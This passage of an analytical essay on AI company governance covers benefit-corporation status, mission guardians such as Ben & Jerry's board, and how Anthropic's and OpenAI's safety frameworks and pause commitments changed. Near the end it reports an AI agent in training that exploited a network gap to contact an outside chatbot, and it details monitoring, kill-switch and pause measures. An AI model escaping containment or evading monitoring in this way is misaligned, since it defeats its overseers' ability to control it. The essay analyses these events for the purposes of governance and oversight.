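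Dropping the status may also have removed an obstacle to xAI's 2026 merger with SpaceX. Under Nevada law, a merger that ends a company's benefit status needs the same two-thirds vote of every class. If xAI had kept the status, a minority of its shareholders might have been able to block the merger, depending on which legal entities took part. Musk controlled both companies, so a separate vote would have been a real check. There is no evidence that anyone had this in mind in 2024.

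Leader drift is only one possible reason for the change. Musk may have wanted more freedom, investors may have wanted a conventional company, or the managers may have thought the annual report wasn't worth the trouble. A year is also too short to reveal a gradual shift. The clearest lesson from xAI is that the people its charter was meant to restrain could remove it without telling anyone else.

### Why public-minded companies turn toward profit

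The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for companies shedding their social commitments under market pressure. It differs from leader drift because it would happen even under a selfless chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hart and Zingales begin with a bidder who offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by doing something harmful, such as polluting more. Suppose a small shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. Refusing to sell is then worth about 10 cents to them, so they accept if the bid offers an extra $50. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result. Boards can anticipate this and may adopt the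 harmful strategy first to keep control. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that this threat was remote at private AI companies, which had few scattered shareholders, and that the danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company and whom it can't easily replace. Someone on a fixed salary has reason to be cautious, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Owning shares gives them a reason to take the gamble. The chapter notes that OpenAI's share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

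OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave and Microsoft could hire them, so they didn't need votes or lawsuits to reverse Altman's dismissal. A PBC charter protects directors from shareholders who sue, but it can't stop engineers from leaving or supply computing power. The chapter therefore concludes that PBC status probably wouldn't have prevented the reversal.

It also considers tying staff pay to safety. A company could grant staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, but someone would have to measure safety fairly, and some harms might appear only after the shares had been paid out. Another idea is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the existing owners' stakes, though few investors may want to lend on those terms.

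The superstakeholder argument is persuasive about OpenAI in 2023, but it relies heavily on that one episode, and the chapter acknowledges that its account of the board's reasoning is speculative. Some employees also had other motives. Rosie Campbell, for example, feared that her colleagues would end up at a less careful company. The argument fits xAI less well, since there is no public evidence that its staff or suppliers pushed for the change. Anthropic has gone public since the chapter appeared, so it now has the scattered shareholders Hart and Zingales had in mind, although its founders' voting share makes a hostile takeover very difficult.

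Cook's ruling weakens one part of their mechanism. Directors of a PBC can no longer claim that the law forces them to sell to the highest bidder, so an AI developer's board could choose a lower offer from a more careful buyer. This is probably the clearest way the charter protects against market pressure.

PBC status helps less with a decision about a single model. Lawfare points out that ordinary company law already gives safety-minded managers considerable leeway, even though business norms push them toward profit. A board at an ordinary company could defend a month's delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business. A PBC's board could also defend a delay that would cost shareholders money they would never recover. That extra protection might matter to a nervous director, but only to one who wants to delay.

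### The same freedom in a leader's hands

A charter that lets directors refuse profit also gives them more ways to justify what they already want. A chief executive could defend launching a model by saying it pays for safety research, or defend keeping it for the company's private use by saying that protects the public. Either decision might be right, but it might also increase the chief executive's wealth or control. Because the charter provides no way to compare these benefits, a board would struggle to show that the decision was wrong.

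This objection to PBCs is strongest where the leader controls the votes. At a company with dispersed owners, shareholders who dislike a director's idea of the public good can elect someone else. But a founder with a majority of the votes can interpret the company's public benefit purpose, appoint the people who review that interpretation and, under Delaware's default rule, probably remove the purpose.

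Still, the charter may add less discretion than this suggests, because an inventive executive at an ordinary company can nearly always justify a decision by appealing to the company's long-term value. The safe harbour also doesn't cover a director with a conflict of interest. If a PBC bought computers from its chief executive's other company, the chief executive couldn't escape scrutiny by citing the public benefit.

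The Delaware Code lets a company write a stricter charter than the law requires. The charter can commit the company to publishing its report every year and using an outside standard. It can also treat a failure to balance the three interests as bad faith, which could expose directors to personal liability. A developer could also require directors to see the complete test results before they approve a release. It would be much easier for a court to check whether directors had seen the results than whether the release had benefited humanity.

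Someone would still have to bring the case. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty, but the Nevada Revised Statutes let a benefit corporation's charter authorise anyone else to sue. A Nevada developer could give that right to a safety organisation that owns no shares. The company could also promise to notify the organisation before any vote to drop its benefit corporation status, to keep the right from being removed as quietly as xAI's public purpose was.

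## Ben and Jerry's independent board

A safety organisation with the right to sue an AI developer would hold power, as trustees and independent directors do. Its leaders might drift toward their own interests, or use their authority for causes it was not meant to serve. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the best-known test of this problem. The independent board that guards its mission worked with the company's owner for about twenty years before the two sides went to court.

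### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares when it went public. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, describe the terms of the sale in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

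Unilever became the only shareholder of Ben and Jerry's. It appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their colleagues and successors by majority vote. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, but it had no control over staff or budgets. The governing documents listed eleven priorities, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission could evolve if it stayed consistent with the company's history, and the company's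 articles described the mission as progressive and nonpartisan. Food Online (2000) reported that two of the directors could sue Unilever, at its expense, if it broke the agreement.

For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the arrangement worked as its designers intended, because the directors objected before the decision took effect and nobody had to go to court.

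### The West Bank decision

Anuradha Mittal, who also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit, became the board's chair in 2018. Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s through a licensee, Avi Zinger, who also supplied the territories Israel occupied in 1967. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. In May 2021, it concluded that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

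On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. As Fried and Reiter explain, Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not easily stop supplying the settlements and keep selling in Israel.

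At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever a few days later, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups, which Mittal would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective.

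That settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November, the board sued again over the payments and over what it described as censorship of its statements, including some about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

### How the owner regained control

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit forced out Mittal and two others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The remaining three independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only two directors, both linked to the owners.

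The former directors called this a purge. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) cites the merger agreement's restrictions on removing independent directors. Magnum said its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. A term limit formally changes who is eligible to serve rather than removing anyone, but here it had the same effect as removal.

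The founders had expected the courts to protect the mission. Twenty-six years later, on 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that he did so largely because he found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the term limit's legality remained open.

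Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Their experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). The company also signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

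In September, Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that the company accused her of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. The allegations are unproven, and her lawyer called the filing part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights.

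If the allegations were true, a guardian would have used her position to benefit her own organisation and allies, which would resemble leader drift. The West Bank decision is criticised as overreach instead, and nobody has shown that Mittal gained money from it. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision was partisan and had no basis in the company's historical mission. In its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), the board described human rights as a core value and pointed to the brand's record on migrants, gay rights and Black Lives Matter. Both readings are defensible because the mission was vague, which left the guardians to interpret the limits of their own power. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, which refer to the good of humanity, are even vaguer.

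### Why guardians might do too much

The usual criticism of mission guardians is that they do too little, because investors, founders and staff who own shares wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians can also do too much. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mission such as benefiting society is open-ended, so a company cannot measure success well enough to reward guardians for it, as it could with profit.
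2. Guardians choose their own successors, so investors cannot replace them after a bad decision.
3. Investors bear the financial loss if a decision goes wrong, and the guardians don't.
4. The guardians' legal duties are too loose to make up for this, because they allow guardians to put other aims ahead of profit.
5. Guardians can therefore badly harm investors, and can damage the mission as well, without anyone being able to stop them in time.

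Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and mission "double trouble", and they find it at two of the three companies that have had such guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever lost billions in market value, and the ice cream stayed on sale where the directors had objected to selling it. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors put the investors' entire stake at risk. Altman kept his job, and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies.

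They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left this risk in place, since the foundation's directors still choose their own successors and can put safety ahead of profit. But they doubt that the current directors will provoke another crisis soon. Competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried is concerned about the long run, and said in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that a company has to imagine successors "who are not as congenial".

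They prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They call this a "kill switch" and expect fear of it to moderate the trustees' demands. They acknowledge that it also makes the trustees less able to pursue the mission. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing gave its founders and employees a larger role in overriding the trust.

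Letting a board choose its own members doesn't always cause trouble. The trustees who control the chocolate maker Hershey choose their own successors and hold about 80% of the votes, but they need the company's profits to fund a school, so what is good for their mission is usually good for investors. The risk comes when mission and profit conflict, which is also when a guardian is most useful.

### How far the case generalises

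Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, and failures are much easier to see because a success, such as the Vermont factory staying open, would not have prompted a paper.

The harm to investors is also hard to measure. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion in the months after the announcement. But around the same time, Unilever released disappointing results as rising commodity prices reduced its margins. Its chief executive said he would retire fourteen months after the announcement, following a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The boycott dispute was expensive, but it is unknown how much of these losses it caused. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

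The damage to the mission is clearer, but it may have happened because the directors had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from handing the business to Zinger. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that this kind of structure exposes a social mission to an unchecked parent company, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Fried and Reiter draw. OpenAI's directors likewise could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. Both boards could start a conflict they were too weak to win, and either a weaker or a stronger board might have avoided that outcome.

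The directors could hardly call the episode a success on the main point, since Zinger can now sell in the West Bank for as long as he likes. But they took a public stand and won a promise of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years, although they say Unilever has missed payments. Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

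Greenfield's view was more mixed. When he resigned in September 2025, he credited the merger agreement with more than 20 years of freedom to speak out but said this independence was gone (Fortune, 2025). At an AI developer, a safeguard that lasted two decades might fail just as the models became most dangerous, though many companies would be glad to have one last that long.

A dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company, so society might reasonably accept quite a few unnecessary delays to prevent one disaster, even if investors would not. Fried and Reiter take no position on whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, but they argue that guardians at only one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would take up any projects the guardians blocked.

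### Guarding the guardians

Guardians cannot resist leaders or investors who can easily remove them for long, but they are unaccountable if nobody can remove them. Fried and Reiter propose a removal power that investors would rarely use, and expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity really is at risk. But if a weapons test gave ambiguous results, investors could sincerely believe that the guardians were exaggerating the danger. The guardians would then face the greatest threat of removal when their independent judgement matters most.

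Fixed terms offer some protection without that threat. Suppose nine guardians each serve a single nine-year term, and one term ends every year. Guardians can't be reappointed, so they don't have to please anyone to keep their seats, and a hostile owner who controlled every new appointment would still need five years to replace a majority. But if the guardians choose their own successors, a like-minded group could stay in control forever. The terms must also be set in advance and protected from later changes, since Magnum used an otherwise ordinary term limit to clear out a board that was suing it. A guardian in a final term also has less to lose from misconduct, as Brazil's second-term mayors did.

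Having outside bodies appoint the guardians addresses the problem of a like-minded group. A court, a scientific academy and a university could each fill some of the seats, so that neither the company nor the sitting guardians chose the next ones. These bodies might have their own politics or know little about AI, but dividing the seats limits the damage any one of them could do. Ben & Jerry's has moved in the other direction. Fried and Reiter cite a report that Magnum planned to choose an independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. The new directors may well prove independent, but knowing what happened to their predecessors could make them less willing to oppose the company.

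Removal for cause covers misconduct, such as hiding a conflict of interest, but not unpopular decisions. A neutral judge or arbitrator has to decide the case, or the owner will decide what counts as misconduct. Under such a rule, Magnum would have had to prove its allegations about the foundation's money before Mittal lost her seat. The West Bank decision would not have been grounds for removal unless the judge or arbitrator found that the board had knowingly exceeded its powers. The rule does little about an honest guardian with poor judgement, who would stay until the term ended.

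A developer could combine all three, with outside bodies appointing guardians to single, staggered terms and an arbitrator deciding whether to remove one early. It could also narrow guardians' powers to limit the harm from their mistakes. A guardian who can delay a release for a month, and must publish reasons, can do far less harm than one who can end a line of business. Investors might accept a guardian with the narrower power even if they had no way to remove that guardian.

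## Published safety frameworks

A guardian who can delay a release needs a standard for when to do so. Leading AI developers have written their own standards in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company can set these rules years before it has a model with those abilities, when nobody knows how much it would lose by following them.

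### How a threshold can bind the person who set it

Suppose that in January a developer publishes a rule about biological weapons. If a model helps a novice in three or more of ten test runs, the company won't sell it until two named safeguards are in place. In September, a new model helps a novice in three runs. By then the chief executive has promised customers a launch date and has a revenue target to meet. The company could still launch without the safeguards, but it would be breaking a public promise, and anyone who saw the test results would know.

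A simple model shows what the promise adds. Let g be what the leader gains by launching now, and h what the leader expects to lose personally if the model causes harm. Let q be the chance that other people recognise a breach of the rule, and s what the breach would then cost the leader in reputation, departing staff or fines. The leader launches if:

g > h + q·s

If an early launch is worth $200 million to a leader who expects to bear almost none of the harm, and a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, getting caught must cost the leader more than $400 million for the rule to work.

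Vague terms reduce q. If the rule covers models that "significantly" help a novice, people can argue about whether three bad runs out of ten are enough, and a leader who also interprets the rule can settle that argument in favour of launching. Avoiding a breach is easiest for a leader who can rewrite the rule, because after a revision in August, a launch in September breaks no promise. People may object to the revision, but the leader can cite many respectable reasons to update a policy.

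In the Swiss experiments, many students who had not endorsed the selfish option chose it once they had more followers and a bigger prize. They did not reliably follow a norm they had agreed to in advance. A written threshold should therefore work better if someone other than the leader decides what it means and when to change it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

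The policy seems to have changed what the company did. In its February post on the third version, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company activated the third level's safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but a cautious rule should lead a company to add safeguards when it is unsure, as Anthropic did.

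Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic said the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that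 contain a trained model, as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also gave "heightened competition" as a reason.

The board had to approve the change, but the people responsible for proposing it were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions the pause would have restrained most directly. The trustees could advise against the change but had no veto.

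Anthropic stressed that it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels, and no public evidence shows that it was avoiding a pause the policy already required. This timing is only mildly reassuring, though, because a leader who expects to reach a burdensome threshold has good reason to move it beforehand, and Anthropic acknowledged that some models had clearly approached its thresholds.

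The company gained the most from the change, because it could continue model training that the old rule might have stopped. Some of its reasons rested on new evidence, especially evidence that the tests could settle little. However, inconclusive tests are at least as good a reason for caution as for flexibility. The argument about competitors concerns what a pause would achieve, not whether the models are safe.

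According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic could reply that the policy always allowed amendments and that the company followed the procedure for making them. That is a fair defence against the claim that it broke a rule, but the freedom to amend the policy also made the promise to pause weaker than it sounded.

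The public got more information in return. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks, and acknowledge when it considers those risks significant in absolute terms. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sensible. This is a form of process accountability. A leader who launches a dangerous model must now explain the decision, but would not be breaking a promise to stop.

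### When Anthropic would still delay

The two remaining firm commitments to delay both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the rate of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, if a normal year's improvements are equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to 81 times as much.

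If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither commitment applies in a close race that includes one careless company. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

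Anthropic has also made many smaller changes. The table gives some of them, with the company's reasons.

| Date | Change | Timing | Who gained | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced prespecified tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold, and allowed six months rather than three between full assessments | Before the third level's safeguards applied | Mainly the company, through more discretion | Fixed tests could miss new risks, and frequent testing left less time to improve the methods |
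| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before developing models at the current level | Before the third level's safeguards applied | The company | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that third-level security must withstand | The month those safeguards took effect | The company | Theft by a few employees added little to the dangers in question |
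| April 2026 | Let the trust approve outside reviewers | Before any review was compulsory | The trust | None beyond a description of the change |
| July 2026 | Specified that the research threshold isn't crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | Before Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed | The company | Internal discussion had exposed problems with the definition |

The May 2025 change deserves the most suspicion because it came just as the standard was about to apply. The argument for it may still be right. If the main danger is that thousands of users could misuse a model, the possibility that an employee might steal it adds little risk. But Anthropic could have made that argument when it first wrote the standard, and the changelog cites no new evidence.

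Most of these revisions gave the company more freedom, as leader drift would. A young company that had written clumsy rules would also loosen some of them as it learned. Market pressure may best explain the largest change, since OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 that let it adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. The changelog ends in July 2026, and Sharma described the same decision-makers at Anthropic in late October.

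### What OpenAI did when a model reached its threshold

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on these safeguards, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

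The April 2025 text left the safeguards for a Critical model to a later update. Not For Private Gain notes that this update was due before any model reached that level. The framework also called for a review at least once a year, but the April 2025 text was still in force in September 2026.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had concluded this only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, including isolated testing and closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required this slowdown.

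Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

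These pauses are the best public evidence that a threshold set in advance can restrain a leading developer. OpenAI acted on preliminary results when it could have waited for certainty. A leader who cared only about speed would probably have argued that the Astra results were inconclusive. OpenAI said that the new security work was very expensive and caused delays, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. The Hugging Face breach also contributed to the decision, so the framework was not the only cause.

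The framework was much less useful for deciding when to resume training. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August and released Astra in early September, still without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised safeguards when it should have applied standards it had already written. The new safeguards may have been excellent, but the people who wanted to resume training had helped decide what would make it safe. A threshold needs written conditions for both starting and ending a pause.

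OpenAI soon paused again. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in the system that connects internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

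In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. If that rule covered the September alert, staff far exceeded the limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed, which suggests a technical fault rather than a leader who wanted to keep going. A company can commit to pausing a run in its safety framework without having a reliable way to do it.

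### The new review rules

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

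In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the rules the company was using by then. A model now moves from research to staff use to release, and OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

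The review before staff use matters most when a leader prefers to use a powerful model privately. Once staff are using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, and OpenAI treats giving staff access as a large change in risk. The earlier debate over OpenAI's safety committee focused on releases, so this review fills part of a gap.

These changes don't look like leader drift, even though they came after a model had reached the threshold, which would normally be a bad sign. They made OpenAI's work slower and more expensive, and two escapes had given the company strong new evidence for them. Their weakness is that the chief executive or a designee still makes the final release decision, as Stokel-Walker noted, although the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to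 日本時事新聞. The company could also loosen the new rules once memories of the escapes fade.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Both companies argue that a rigid promise can fail if competitors make none. If a careful developer stops for a year while a careless one releases an equally dangerous model, the public faces the danger anyway, and the careful developer loses money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. Anthropic writes in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

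The argument is strongest for a long pause when competitors are close behind. It is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Anthropic did not join that pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That may have been true, but Anthropic was judging its own models while a competitor had slowed down.

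Every developer can also use the argument at the same time. Suppose three companies each promise to stop if the other two do. If none of them can verify what the others are doing, all three may continue even though they would have preferred to stop. Under Anthropic's second commitment, one competitor with weak safeguards is enough to release the company from its promise. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know whether the conditions apply, so its leaders will have to use their judgement just when a delay would be most expensive.

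A company could limit the burden of a promise without making it depend on anyone else. For example, it could commit to a 60-day pause whenever a model crosses a threshold, whatever its competitors do. The board would have to vote and publish its reasons to extend the pause or end it early. Sixty days might not be enough to fix a serious problem, but it would give other companies and governments time to respond, and no leader could use a competitor's actions as a reason to avoid the pause.

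Agreements between developers would allow longer pauses. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but noted that the companies might struggle to agree. OpenAI has since said it will seek international standards for when development should slow or stop. These proposals would address market pressure directly, but they would do less to protect decisions from leaders' drift toward self-interest unless someone outside the companies could decide when the conditions for a pause had been met.

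### What California and the European Union can enforce

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to TensorFeed, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

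The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Judging by the value of the foundation's stake, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost its owners more than $7 billion. In the model above, a $1 million fine barely changes s. A lawsuit could still matter because it would expose internal documents and show customers and staff that the company had broken its word.

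The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe up to $1.5 billion. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, which also calls for a safety and security framework, to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Fines apply to breaches of the Act itself, so a company that departed from its framework might avoid one by showing that it had met its legal duties in another way.

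OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy both sets of rules. In some respects it is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the older framework's. It also adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, although OpenAI describes its approach to that category as exploratory.

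But the newer document leaves out several of the older one's most demanding promises. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer document does not commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold. It also applies mostly to released models and gives the Safety Advisory Group a smaller role. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing, but under the newer document OpenAI "may solicit" outside advice. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the document does not say the committee must approve them.

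The new law, not new evidence about danger, prompted the change, which came before Astra reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI gained by keeping its most demanding promises out of the document that California can enforce. In announcing the new framework, OpenAI wrote that the older one is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The August pauses support that claim, because OpenAI acted on the older framework three months after publishing the new, narrower one. But it did so voluntarily, and a future leader might choose not to.

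Anthropic has made a similar division, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addressing legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Having two documents may be convenient, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but it also fits the incentive that SB 53 creates. The law specifies which topics a framework must address and leaves most of the content to the company. A developer can therefore be penalized for failing to pause if it promised to do so, but faces little risk of a penalty if it promised only to "consider" pausing.

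The form of a promise affects how easily anyone can enforce it. OpenAI's legal framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. A court would find it hard to determine whether that judgement was wrong, but could much more easily establish whether the company published a change within 30 days.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith. A developer that advertised a pause rule and secretly ignored it could therefore be breaking the law, even if the rule appeared only in a voluntary document, though openly deleting the rule would probably be legal.

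Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum terms for every large developer. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the state laws. Such a framework could reduce that incentive if Congress wrote demanding terms, but weak terms could make matters worse. Companies could also restrict their own power to rewrite the rules. For example, a stricter threshold could take effect at once, while a looser one would take effect only after six months and never apply to a model already in training. Under this rule, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would have bound it until late August. If a rule proved harmful, an independent body could approve an earlier change, provided that the leaders who wanted the change had no vote.

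## Outside evaluators and employees who report problems

A rule about pausing does little if the people who could enforce it never learn that a model has crossed the threshold. Boards get most of their information from executives. After the ambiguous weapons test, the directors might read that the model had passed, while the researchers who ran the test knew about the three bad runs out of ten. An outside evaluator could find those runs in the company's records, or one of the researchers could report them.

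Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. At an AI developer, even insiders may miss problems. Gadinis cites Anthropic's warnings to investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that it may lose sight of its own processes because Claude, its model, writes most of its code. An independent check could therefore help an honest chief executive find problems that insiders missed, as well as restrain a self-serving one.

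### Evaluators inside the company

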